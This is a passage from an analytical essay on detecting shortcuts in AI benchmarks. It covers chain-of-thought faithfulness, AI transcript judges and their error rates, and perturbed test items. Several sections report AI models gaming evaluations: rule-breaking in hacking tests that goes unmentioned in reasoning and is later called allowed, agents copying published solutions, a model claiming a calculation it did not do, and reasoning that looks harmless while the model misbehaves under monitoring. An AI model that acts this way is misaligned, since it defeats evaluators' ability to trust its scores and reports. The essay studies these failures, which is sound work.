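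Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it generally valid for measuring how well models do school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised the scores. Its creators also wrote that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and "logical reasoning". That claim has less support, because the score doesn't separate the two skills. Bean and colleagues recommend labelling how much of each skill every problem needs.

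When people can't agree on how to define an ability, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what it is not, for example that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning. Benchmark designers could do the same for shortcuts by publishing a list, before testing begins, of methods that won't count as evidence of the ability. Some cases would still be borderline, but a judge who flagged a solution could cite a published rule, and model developers couldn't complain that the judge had invented the objection after seeing the answer.

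## Can written explanations and the judges who read them show which method was used?

A published list of methods that don't count is useful only if someone can tell which method a model used. Most of the evidence for that comes from text the model wrote, which a person or another AI model then labelled. The model may describe a method it didn't use, and the labeller may misjudge the description.

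An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. If someone guesses that 47 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and then writes 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 underneath, the calculation correctly explains why the answer is 47. But it is unfaithful as an explanation of how they found the answer, because they guessed.

### Solutions, rules, reasoning text and actions

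How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can check whether a written solution to a mathematics problem establishes the answer, even without knowing whether the model guessed first. Ren and colleagues mostly made this kind of check when they looked for shortcuts in solutions to hard science and mathematics questions. Their judges saw only the problem and the solution, so a flag means that the model didn't write down a proper derivation at the step that mattered, though it may still have had one.

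A few demonstrations can't prove the rule behind a ConceptARC visual puzzle, so the rule a model gives is interesting mainly as a sign of what the model did. Beger and colleagues note that the models returned these rules with the output grid as part of their answers, not as notes made while working. Giving the intended rule shows that a model can state the concept, but it doesn't establish that the rule is faithful, meaning that the model used the concept to make the grid.

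Reasoning text, or chain of thought (CoT), is what a model writes before its answer and can use as working notes. It is closer to the process than a rule written for the reader, but outsiders can't always see it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes that some providers show only a paraphrased summary of the hidden reasoning. The study also examined the visible text that came with 697 wrong answers to counting problems. In 434 of them, nobody could have derived the model's number from that text. Sometimes the number appeared before any counting, and the rest of the text only confirmed it.

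A record of an agent's actions is more reliable than a written explanation in one respect, since the computer logs the commands and the model can't misdescribe them. The transcript can therefore establish that an agent downloaded a published solution. But the commands alone may not show whether an agent that opened a walkthrough copied it or found it unhelpful and solved the task properly.

### Rules that match the grids

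Beger and colleagues compared each model's rule with the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was right. They left out unclear rules and missing or badly formatted grids. With digits as input, the rule described the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. With pictures, the figures were 97.4%, 93.6% and 96.6%, respectively.

So the models rarely wrote one rule and visibly followed another. But different rules often give the same grid. If the top and bottom objects in a test grid are also the two smallest, a model could remove the two smallest objects, write "remove the top and bottom objects", and its output would still match its explanation perfectly. The match is evidence of which rule the model used only on grids where the two rules would give different results.

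Even there, the model might have found the grid first and then written a rule to fit it, so a match shows only that the two are consistent. To test whether the rule caused the grid, researchers would have to change the rule partway through, let the model continue, and see whether the grid changed too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends interventions of this kind before anyone treats reasoning text as an explanation. About a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers it reviewed explicitly used the text to interpret models.

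The results for pictures also depend on lenient labelling. When Gemini stated the intended rule for a picture, its grid was wrong about four times in five, yet its rules were still judged to match its grids 93.6% of the time. The labellers apparently overlooked errors they attributed to misreading the picture, such as an object one cell out of place. That makes sense if the aim is to work out what the model was trying to do, but it means a "match" can include a grid that the rule wouldn't produce.

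It is probably also easier for a model to be consistent within one response than across several. The later PotARCin study tested models several times on the same puzzle, and the models' wrong answers seldom followed the rule they had correctly written as a program.

Automated tools can check consistency on a larger scale. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes an AI reader that labels whether a model's reasoning agrees with its final answer. The reader's instructions forbid it to judge whether the answer is correct or to make claims about the model's internal processes. These limits seem right.

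### Reasoning text that leaves out the cause

Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues, in "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025), found that a plausible chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers often test for this by giving a model a question that is too hard for it, along with a clue that reveals the answer, such as a line of metadata. If the model answers correctly, it presumably used the clue, so the researchers check whether its reasoning text mentions the clue, which it often doesn't.

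The setup has a weakness with multiple-choice questions. The model will sometimes guess correctly without using the clue, and then appear to have used it and hidden that.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, and compared this with when its text reached that answer. The two times often differed, most commonly because the model had already settled on an answer while its text was still working towards it. The method measures only timing, and it may miss an answer that the model encodes in a more complicated way.

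Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, while it solved mathematics problems. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that on one difficult problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the trace showed that it had guessed. When the researchers supplied an expected answer and asked the model to check it, the model worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that led to it. A judge who read only the text could have mistaken either solution for a real calculation. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

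Written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right, and this is easier to measure. In Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues' *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a program generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each solution step should use, so another program can check every line. The researchers trained small models from scratch on correct solutions with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

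On the hardest problems, the main model got 58.0% of the answers right, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid steps. Over half of the invalid solutions had no mistakes in arithmetic or form and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. In one problem, for example, two different quantities both equal 21. A step that adds the wrong one still gets the right total, so a reader who checks only the sums will miss the error.

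The researchers then trained another model on solutions with about a tenth of the text scrambled. It got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, about the same as before, although none of its written solutions passed the check. So text can help a model reach an answer without being a valid argument for it. Puduppully and colleagues add that invalid steps don't prove that no useful reasoning took place, and that they didn't measure faithfulness. Their models were also tiny by current standards, so the 31.6% is weak evidence about commercial ones. The more relevant finding is that the steps were nearly always valid on familiar kinds of problems but less reliable on harder ones, which are the kind new benchmarks use.

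For agents, the best evidence comes from the UK's AISI, which studied models' attempts to break the rules in hacking tests. The models often didn't reason about the rule-breaking action in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for it, because it adjusts how much it writes at each step. Some models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

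Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either. They didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but called it allowed. AISI accepts that this may have been a real misunderstanding, in which case the answer was honest but still didn't help an evaluator find the affected runs. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a related problem, that models don't acknowledge the influence of their own reasoning text.

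### The case for reading it anyway

Evaluators may not need explanations to be completely faithful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) repeated Anthropic's experiments with clues, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that guessing would not work. METR also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue might state the answer, while a harder one might be an email that says to solve a brainteaser and add 4.

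Whether a model's written reasoning revealed its use of a clue depended heavily on how complicated the clue was. METR collected 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing anything down. The model plausibly left out both its main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these runs. It seems that a model can use a simple clue silently but has to work through a complicated one in the text.

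METR then had o3 read the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It still caught 99% when the clue was easy enough for the model to understand without writing anything, even though the reasoning often didn't mention such clues.

These conditions favoured the detector. Models often ignored the clues and tried to solve the problem, so METR used what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to get them to use the clues. The runs with clues also involved problems that the model couldn't otherwise solve, so its text may have contained a failed attempt followed by a correct answer, which is easy to notice. An ordinary shortcut in a benchmark may be much less obvious.

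If METR's explanation is right, reasoning text should reveal laborious shortcuts better than easy ones. A model that tries 35 candidates one after another probably has to write some of them down, but a model can pick the middle of five choices or remember the answer without writing down how it did so.

Nwadike and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that evaluators should judge a model's written reasoning steps, testing whether they are both valid and faithful. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, which limits how many steps it can take without writing when each step depends on the last. When a problem needs a long search made up of such steps, the model gets around this limit by recording its progress in text and reading it back. The written steps are then part of the computation as well as a report of it.

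This seems right as long as evaluators run those tests. The text could also become less useful, since earlier research cited in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* found that models trained under monitoring can write harmless-looking reasoning while misbehaving. For now, few other sources give as much detail about individual items, and most of the objections apply to believing the text without checking it, not to reading it.

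### How often people agree on a label

Even when an explanation is faithful, someone has to judge which method it describes. For ConceptARC, four people independently labelled 192 rules from 48 test items. Each item had one rule from each of the three AI models and one from a person. On average, two labellers chose the same class 84.8% of the time.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because two people who both call most rules correct-intended will often agree without reading them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

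kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. Beger and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.70. Together with 84.8% agreement, this implies a chance agreement of about 49%, since (0.848 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.70. The labellers therefore achieved about 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is usually considered good for this kind of judgement.

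A single labeller would still disagree with a colleague on about one rule in seven. The labels in the main study should be somewhat more reliable, because a second person reviewed each one and the team discussed the doubtful cases. But agreement doesn't protect against a bias that everyone shares. If all four labellers think that a rule about paths to the border is too far from the concept of "outside", they will agree with one another even though a different group might not.

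### Tools that read transcripts

People can label 192 rules by hand, but not thousands of agent transcripts, each dozens of pages long. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the US centre had AI models read them instead. Each reader received the whole transcript, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating for that benchmark. The list included examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new. Three readers each gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5.

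*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from several evaluators, including AISI, CAISI and METR, on building tools that use an AI to read transcripts. It recommends first reading some transcripts by hand, especially successes that took suspiciously few steps. The AI reader should explain its verdict before giving it and quote the passage it relies on, because AI readers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Evaluators should then test the tool against human labels. If it only reports suspicious cases, people should also read a sample of the cases it didn't report to find out what it misses.

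Their worked example is a tool for finding transcripts in which an agent refused a hacking task. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so the team wrote definitions of four categories and gave them to an AI model. At first it sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it. After some corrections, the tool scored 0.998 on 400 samples, where 1 would mean that it found every refusal and raised no false alarms. (The guide names GPT-5 as the reader but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4.)

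That figure shouldn't raise expectations for tools that look for shortcuts. A refusal is usually plain from the text, and a single researcher could label the samples. It is much harder to tell whether a model guessed instead of carrying out the step that an item was meant to test. The team also revised its definitions after looking at the errors and then tested the tool on the same samples again, which tends to inflate the second result. Dubois and colleagues list the right number of test samples and the effect of long transcripts on accuracy among the open questions.

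Not every team has checked its tool in this way. In an earlier study of 6,390 transcripts, UK AISI used keyword searches and an AI reader that saw one message at a time, and assumed for the write-up that the reader's labels were accurate. The study's most serious finding required only simple methods. One model's transcripts were often unusually long, and in about 30% of its attempts nearly every message was an apology for not helping. Its low score on those tasks therefore didn't measure whether it could do them.

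A team's claims depend on how it handles flagged cases. People at CAISI confirmed every successful case of cheating, which removes false alarms but not misses, so CAISI can reasonably call its rates lower bounds. AISI repeatedly adjusted its monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it missed. If even 2% of honest runs still set off the monitor, about 9 of the 37 or so flagged runs by Claude Mythos Preview would be false alarms.

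### What the AI panel got wrong

Ren and colleagues tested their panel of AI judges against experts with doctorates in the relevant subjects, who labelled 300 solutions without seeing the AI verdicts. The published error counts cover 293 of these. The experts found shortcuts in 103, and the panel missed 40 of them (39%). The panel wrongly flagged 32 (17%) of the 190 solutions that the experts considered clean.

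The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, but a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on 64.8%. Kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.45. In chemistry, the panel's agreement was 64.9%, slightly below the 67% for a judge that never flagged anything, and the panel caught only 44% of the shortcuts, compared with 76% in mathematics.

An analysis of an earlier version, in which a single AI model did most of the judging, helps explain the misses. That judge tended to reward text that looked like a derivation. One model wrote in its solution that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. In chemistry, a judge may have to work out the composition of several rival compounds to catch a shortcut, so it needs to be able to do the chemistry itself.

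Some flags were wrong because the judge mistook an honest error for a fabrication, or a check of every case for a brute-force search. About 3% of the sampled problems were faulty, and in two cases a model's attempts to handle an impossible question looked suspicious as a result.

The measured shortcut rate also depends heavily on the choice of judge. On the same sample of 300 solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4% as using shortcuts and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. A study with only one judge could have reported nearly twice as many shortcuts in these solutions, depending on which judge it used.

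### Correcting the rate for judge error

If the error rates are known, it is possible to estimate the true rate of shortcuts from the flagged rate. Sensitivity is the share of real shortcuts that the judges flag, and specificity is the share of clean solutions that they leave alone. If t is the true rate, then

flagged rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the shortcuts that the judges caught, and the second counts their false alarms. Solving for t gives

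t = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the expert sample, the panel caught 63 of 103 shortcuts, for a sensitivity of 0.612, and cleared 158 of 190 clean solutions, for a specificity of 0.832. It flagged 95 of the 293 solutions, or 0.324. The formula gives (0.324 + 0.832 − 1) / (0.612 + 0.832 − 1) = 0.156 / 0.444, or about 35%. This necessarily matches the rate the experts found, because the error rates came from the same solutions, so the calculation is useful only on a different set.

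Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the misses in this sample outnumbered the false alarms. But the number of misses depends on how many shortcuts the sample contains. The table shows how a panel with these error rates would classify 100 solutions.

| True shortcuts | Missed | False alarms | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 25.7 |
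| 30 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 30.1 |
| 50 | 19.4 | 8.4 | 39.0 |

Misses and false alarms cancel out when the true shortcut rate is 0.168 / (0.388 + 0.168), or about 30%. Below that, the panel flags more solutions than actually use shortcuts. It flagged 22.0% of GPT-5.5's solutions, for example, but the corrected rate would be about 12%. So the claim that every rate is a lower bound doesn't follow for models that take few shortcuts.

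The correction can't be quite right either, because it gives Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro negative shortcut rates. With a specificity of 0.832, the panel should flag 16.8% of solutions even from a model that never takes a shortcut, but it flagged only 12.3% of Kimi-K3's and 14.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The mismatch is larger on easy textbook problems, where the panel flagged 2.2% of solutions, so its specificity there must have been at least 97.8%.

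One reason is that Ren and colleagues drew a large share of the expert sample from solutions their first AI judge had flagged, because a random sample would have contained too few shortcuts. The shortcuts in the expert sample are therefore more often the obvious kind that AI judges catch, and the clean solutions are more often the suspicious-looking kind that AI judges wrongly flag. On ordinary solutions, the panel's sensitivity is probably lower than 61% and its specificity probably higher than 83%.

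Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer their own correction, which raises the rates. Experts confirmed 62.6% of the solutions that the first judge had flagged and found shortcuts in 20.7% of those it had passed. Oversampling flagged solutions doesn't distort either percentage, because each describes only one group. Combining such percentages with the share of the full collection that the first judge flagged raises the estimate from about 13% to 22% in physics, from 21% to 38% in chemistry and from 31% to 37% in mathematics.

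This is good evidence that the judges under-count shortcuts for the three models in the expert sample as a group. The estimates are also higher than the panel's rates for these models in each subject. But the percentages depend on how common shortcuts are, so they can't be applied to a model that takes far fewer. The same formula would give a shortcut rate of 20.7% for a model with no flagged solutions, and about 22% for the easy textbook problems.

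So the panel may under-count on average and still over-count for some models. Suppose its sensitivity were 50% and its specificity 90% on ordinary solutions by strong models. The break-even point would be 0.10 / (0.50 + 0.10), or about 17%. Correcting for these errors would raise GPT-5.5's rate from 22% to 30% and lower Kimi-K3's from 12.3% to about 6% and Gemini's from 14.1% to about 10%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 would grow from about 10 points to 24. These error rates are invented, but they are compatible with the flagged rates for all three models.

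Nobody has measured the panel's error rates for most of the models. The experts labelled only solutions from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also the judges. The panel had to vote unanimously to flag a solution from these three models but not from the other eight, so it probably caught more of the other models' shortcuts and also raised more false alarms.

Correction also makes the results less precise. With the measured error rates, the formula divides by 0.444, which more than doubles the margin of error. A flagged rate of 22% from 320 solutions has a margin of about 4.5 points, which grows to about 10 points after correction. The error rates are also uncertain, since the sensitivity was estimated from only 103 shortcuts and could be off by about 9 points. Checking whether a particular model's rate is too high or too low would require expert labels for a random sample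 of that model's solutions, including those the panel passed.

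## Can altered test items expose shortcuts without reading any reasoning?

An evaluator can look for a shortcut by changing each item in a way that spoils the suspected shortcut but shouldn't matter to a solver using the intended method, and then comparing the scores. This doesn't rely on the model's explanation or on a judge. Pfungst tested Clever Hans this way, putting blinders on the horse while keeping the sums the same.

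In the invented question about multiples of 3 and 5, the right answer, 47, was also the middle value among the choices. If the choices become 47, 50, 53, 56 and 59, the right answer is still 47 but the middle value is now 53. A model that calculates should do equally well on both versions. This comparison doesn't require anyone to read the model's solutions, which was necessary when Ren and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts.

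Researchers mostly alter items by changing their surface form, withholding information that the intended method needs, or cutting off access to the answer.

### Digits replaced by symbols

Many of the rules that Beger and colleagues labelled as unintended relied on the digits that stand for colours, so the team tested whether a model would do worse without digits. In the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, ARC-AGI-1, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, they replaced every 0 with an exclamation mark, every 1 with a question mark, and so on up to 9. GPT-5.2 then attempted both the digit and symbol versions twice.

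| Puzzles | Run | Digits | Symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is probably not due to chance, since two runs with the same characters differed by only about 4 points. The size of the drop on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain.

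Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digit format through training on ARC puzzles, and that it may also use numerical shortcuts. A model trained on many digit grids may read them more accurately even if it always uses the intended rule, whereas a shortcut based on the larger digit can't work when there are no digits. Models also process text in chunks, and a row of symbols may split less regularly than a row of digits. The team calls the experiment preliminary, and the drop can't be checked against their ConceptARC rule labels because those labels don't cover GPT-5.2.

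### New versions of mathematics problems

Mathematics suits this approach because a program can generate many versions of a problem and calculate their answers. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 school problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, so remembering the original answer doesn't help. All 25 models tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

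Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change for only 8. They also noticed that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Their statistical model separates the two effects:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × variant + c × γ + u

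"Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u accounts for some templates being harder than others. γ measures the size of the numbers in a problem as the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so a problem containing 5 and 20 has γ = 2.0, while one containing 45 and 320 has γ ≈ 4.2. The study subtracts the average γ before fitting, which doesn't affect b. If b is still clearly negative with γ in the formula, larger numbers probably don't explain the whole drop. For half of the 8 models, b was no longer significant once γ was included.

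In another test, the models wrote short programs so that a computer did the arithmetic. The drop for one small model, phi-2, disappeared, which suggests that calculation errors had caused it. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

The other 12 models may still have been affected, because a real drop of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original problems. All 20 models are also small and old by current standards.

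MATH-Perturb, by Huang and colleagues (2025), altered competition problems in two ways. Simple changes leave the original solution method usable, while hard changes require a different one. A drop in score on the hard versions can show that a model keeps applying a familiar method where it no longer works, but the altered problems may also be harder for anyone.

Newer models are less affected by many such changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 text transformations to problems from AIME, the American school competition, and found the leading models largely resilient, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) altered science tasks for AI agents and found that average accuracy across eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, fell from 88.7% to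 83.2%.

Individual problems can show much larger drops. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 always solved one olympiad geometry problem as written, but only 60% of the time after a rewording that kept the meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another problem fell from 60% to 30% after harmless typing errors. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such drops happen.

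Automatically generated versions can also have wrong reference answers. The template for that geometry problem takes the three sides of a triangle and calculates a length as a fraction, but its program only tries denominators below 1,000. With BC = 101, CA = 110 and AB = 40, which satisfy the stated limits, the exact denominator is 3,714,081. The program would return the wrong answer, and a model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. This doesn't affect the rewording result, and the organisers can avoid it by choosing suitable sides, but someone has to check the reference answers.

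### Picture questions without the pictures

Researchers can also withhold information that the intended method needs. That method should then fail, so correct answers suggest a shortcut. The older language-inference test did this by hiding one of the two sentences, and researchers now do the same with questions about images.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The table shows the three multiple-choice benchmarks for which the study gives exact counts. MicroVQA asks about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM about medical images, and MMMU-Pro about academic subjects. The last column covers only the questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without images.

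| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
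| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing among four choices gives 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 45%. Asadi and colleagues state that every model scored more without images than the images added. By their own figures, this isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, which scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

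The last column is hard to interpret. About a quarter of the questions remained, but three models guessing independently among five choices would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the original questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing, so those questions are probably harder than average or worded in a way that points to a wrong answer. The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-5.1 normally relies on the text.

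The wording of the prompt also matters. GPT-5.1 mostly did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. In a separate test without such a warning, models confidently described nonexistent images in over 60% of cases on average. Those descriptions would have looked like careful observation to a reader, but they can't have been, because the researchers had provided no image.

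Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading image models and the average radiologist. This proves that the questions contain strong clues, but not that the other models used them, because a model may use the image even when it could have guessed the answer without it. The team doesn't claim that models never use images.

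How much of the score remains without the image depends heavily on the benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Some items need only general knowledge, and in others the wording leaves one plausible choice. But in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 points on the basic version of the questions when the image was removed.

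Nearly all of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) require the picture or video. Without it, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, and the model correctly answered no without seeing either. Requiring three correct answers in a row cuts the chance of passing such a yes-or-no question by coin flip from 50% to 12.5%.

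Evaluators can also remove a premise from a mathematics problem, in which case the right response is to say that the problem has no definite answer. In an example from Štefánik and colleagues, Qwen3.5's score on one such problem fell from 100% to 10%. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a correct answer to a picture question without the picture, since the model may have filled the gap with a reasonable assumption. Giving the original problem's answer would be more suspicious. Golsefid (2026) found in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that four models reliably noticed missing information in school problems but often calculated an answer from an impossible premise.

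### Removing access to the answer

For agents, the equivalent test is to close the route to the answer and see what score remains. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define the gap as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. They calculate G only where a fair comparison exists, such as a rerun after a repair. Five cases qualified, two of them from another team's reports on EdgeBench, an agent benchmark. Scores run from 0 to 1.

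| Test | Source of the higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the evaluation software | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Error messages that revealed the hidden targets | 0.835 |
| Causal-discovery task | The order of the variables gave away part of the answer | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Copying from the paper behind the task | 0.447 |

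In the causal-discovery task, the agent receives measurements of several variables and has to work out which ones influence which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, so a solver could rule out later variables as causes. Using this shortcut raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables removes the clue without making the intended analysis harder. Shao and colleagues built this case deliberately, so it shows how much the shortcut can raise the score, but not how often agents use it.

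Frontier Science is an OpenAI benchmark of research tasks, and agents often found the paper behind a task and copied its solution. Shao and colleagues say that removing access to the answer lowered the score by 0.447, which is exactly the difference between the average for runs that closely matched the paper (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403). They therefore seem to have compared runs that copied with runs on the same tasks that didn't, rather than blocking the paper and rerunning the agents. Runs that missed the paper may also have been poorer attempts in other ways, which would explain part of the gap.

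The gap also applies only to the runs that copied. If 70% of runs copied and averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403, the benchmark score would be about 0.72. Without the copying, it would fall by 0.31, not 0.447. The five cases are the ones for which a comparison happened to exist, so they don't give an average for agent benchmarks.

Running the agents again with the source blocked would be stronger evidence, but the block has to cover only the source paper and copies of it. That would leave the intended method intact, whereas cutting off all internet access would also remove the manuals and background reading that a researcher would normally use.

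### Controls for other causes of a drop

Models often lose points after changes that don't target any shortcut. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos alone lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, about as much as GPT-5.2 lost on ARC-AGI-1 when symbols replaced the digits. *Brittlebench* (2026) rewrote prompts without changing their meaning and found average drops of 0.4 to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 to 9.3 for GPT-5, depending on the kind of change.

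A control change can help separate these effects. It should be as disruptive as the main change but break neither the intended method nor the shortcut. For the ARC puzzles, an evaluator could replace the digits with letters in alphabetical order (a for 0, b for 1 and so on). The format would be unfamiliar, but a rule about the larger digit would still work as a rule about the later letter. If a model scored 77% with digits, 70% with ordered letters and 63% with symbols, the unfamiliar format would account for about 7 points of the 14-point drop, and only the other 7 could be due to losing the order. This assumes that letters and symbols are equally hard to read, so it would be worth trying several sets of characters. Beger and colleagues tested only digits and symbols, so their 14-point drop can't be divided this way.

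Evaluators should also check whether the altered items are inherently harder than the originals. They can match the size of the numbers across the two versions, as Długosz and colleagues' analysis suggests, or have people solve both. They should count refusals separately, because refusing a strange-looking prompt gives no evidence about a model's method.

Even with good controls, an average drop doesn't identify the items the model solved by shortcut. Suppose a model gets 77 of 100 items right in the original form and 63 in the altered form. It may have lost 14 items and gained none, or lost 30 and gained 16. The drop is 14 points in both cases, but its margin of error is about 7 points in the first and 13 in the second. Publishing the results for each pair of original and altered items would show which happened.

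A single changed answer is also weak evidence. A model that solves an item 80% of the time in either form will still get the original right and the altered version wrong in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2). Štefánik and colleagues plan to address this by testing many versions of each problem and excluding unclear cases. They label a model's success on a problem non-robust if the model solves the original but fails most of the altered versions. This identifies fragile items, but the cause could still be something other than a shortcut.

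### Shortcuts that survive the change

A stable score is evidence only against shortcuts that the change would have broken. For example, Gemini's rule of removing the two smallest objects works equally well with digits or symbols.

Developers can also build a model whose performance is unaffected by a particular change. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system for Sudoku and ARC that is guaranteed to give the same solution when the symbols or colours are swapped. The system would pass a colour-swapping test perfectly, even if it solved every puzzle by a shortcut based on object sizes.

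## Does a model use the same method from one item to the next?

Evaluators usually find out how a model solved some of the items and then describe its method in general. This works only if the model is fairly consistent. A model may use a different method when given the invented question about multiples of 3 and 5 a second time. It may also switch methods on another question of the same type, such as one about multiples of 4 and 7. And a model that reasons properly about multiples may still take shortcuts on a different type of question, such as geometry.

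### The same puzzles, run three times

Identical prompts can lead to different answers because the models' output involves some randomness. Beger and colleagues tested this by giving o3, Claude and Gemini the same 48 items three times. The items were the three test grids from the first ConceptARC puzzle for each of the 16 concepts. The models received the grids as digits and couldn't use Python.

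| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 74.3% | 61.1% | 68.8% |
| Correct-intended rules | 59.9% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| Correct-unintended rules | 31.7% | 19.4% | 36.4% |
| Items with the same result (right or wrong) in all three runs | 81.3% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Items with the same rule label in all three runs | 54.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
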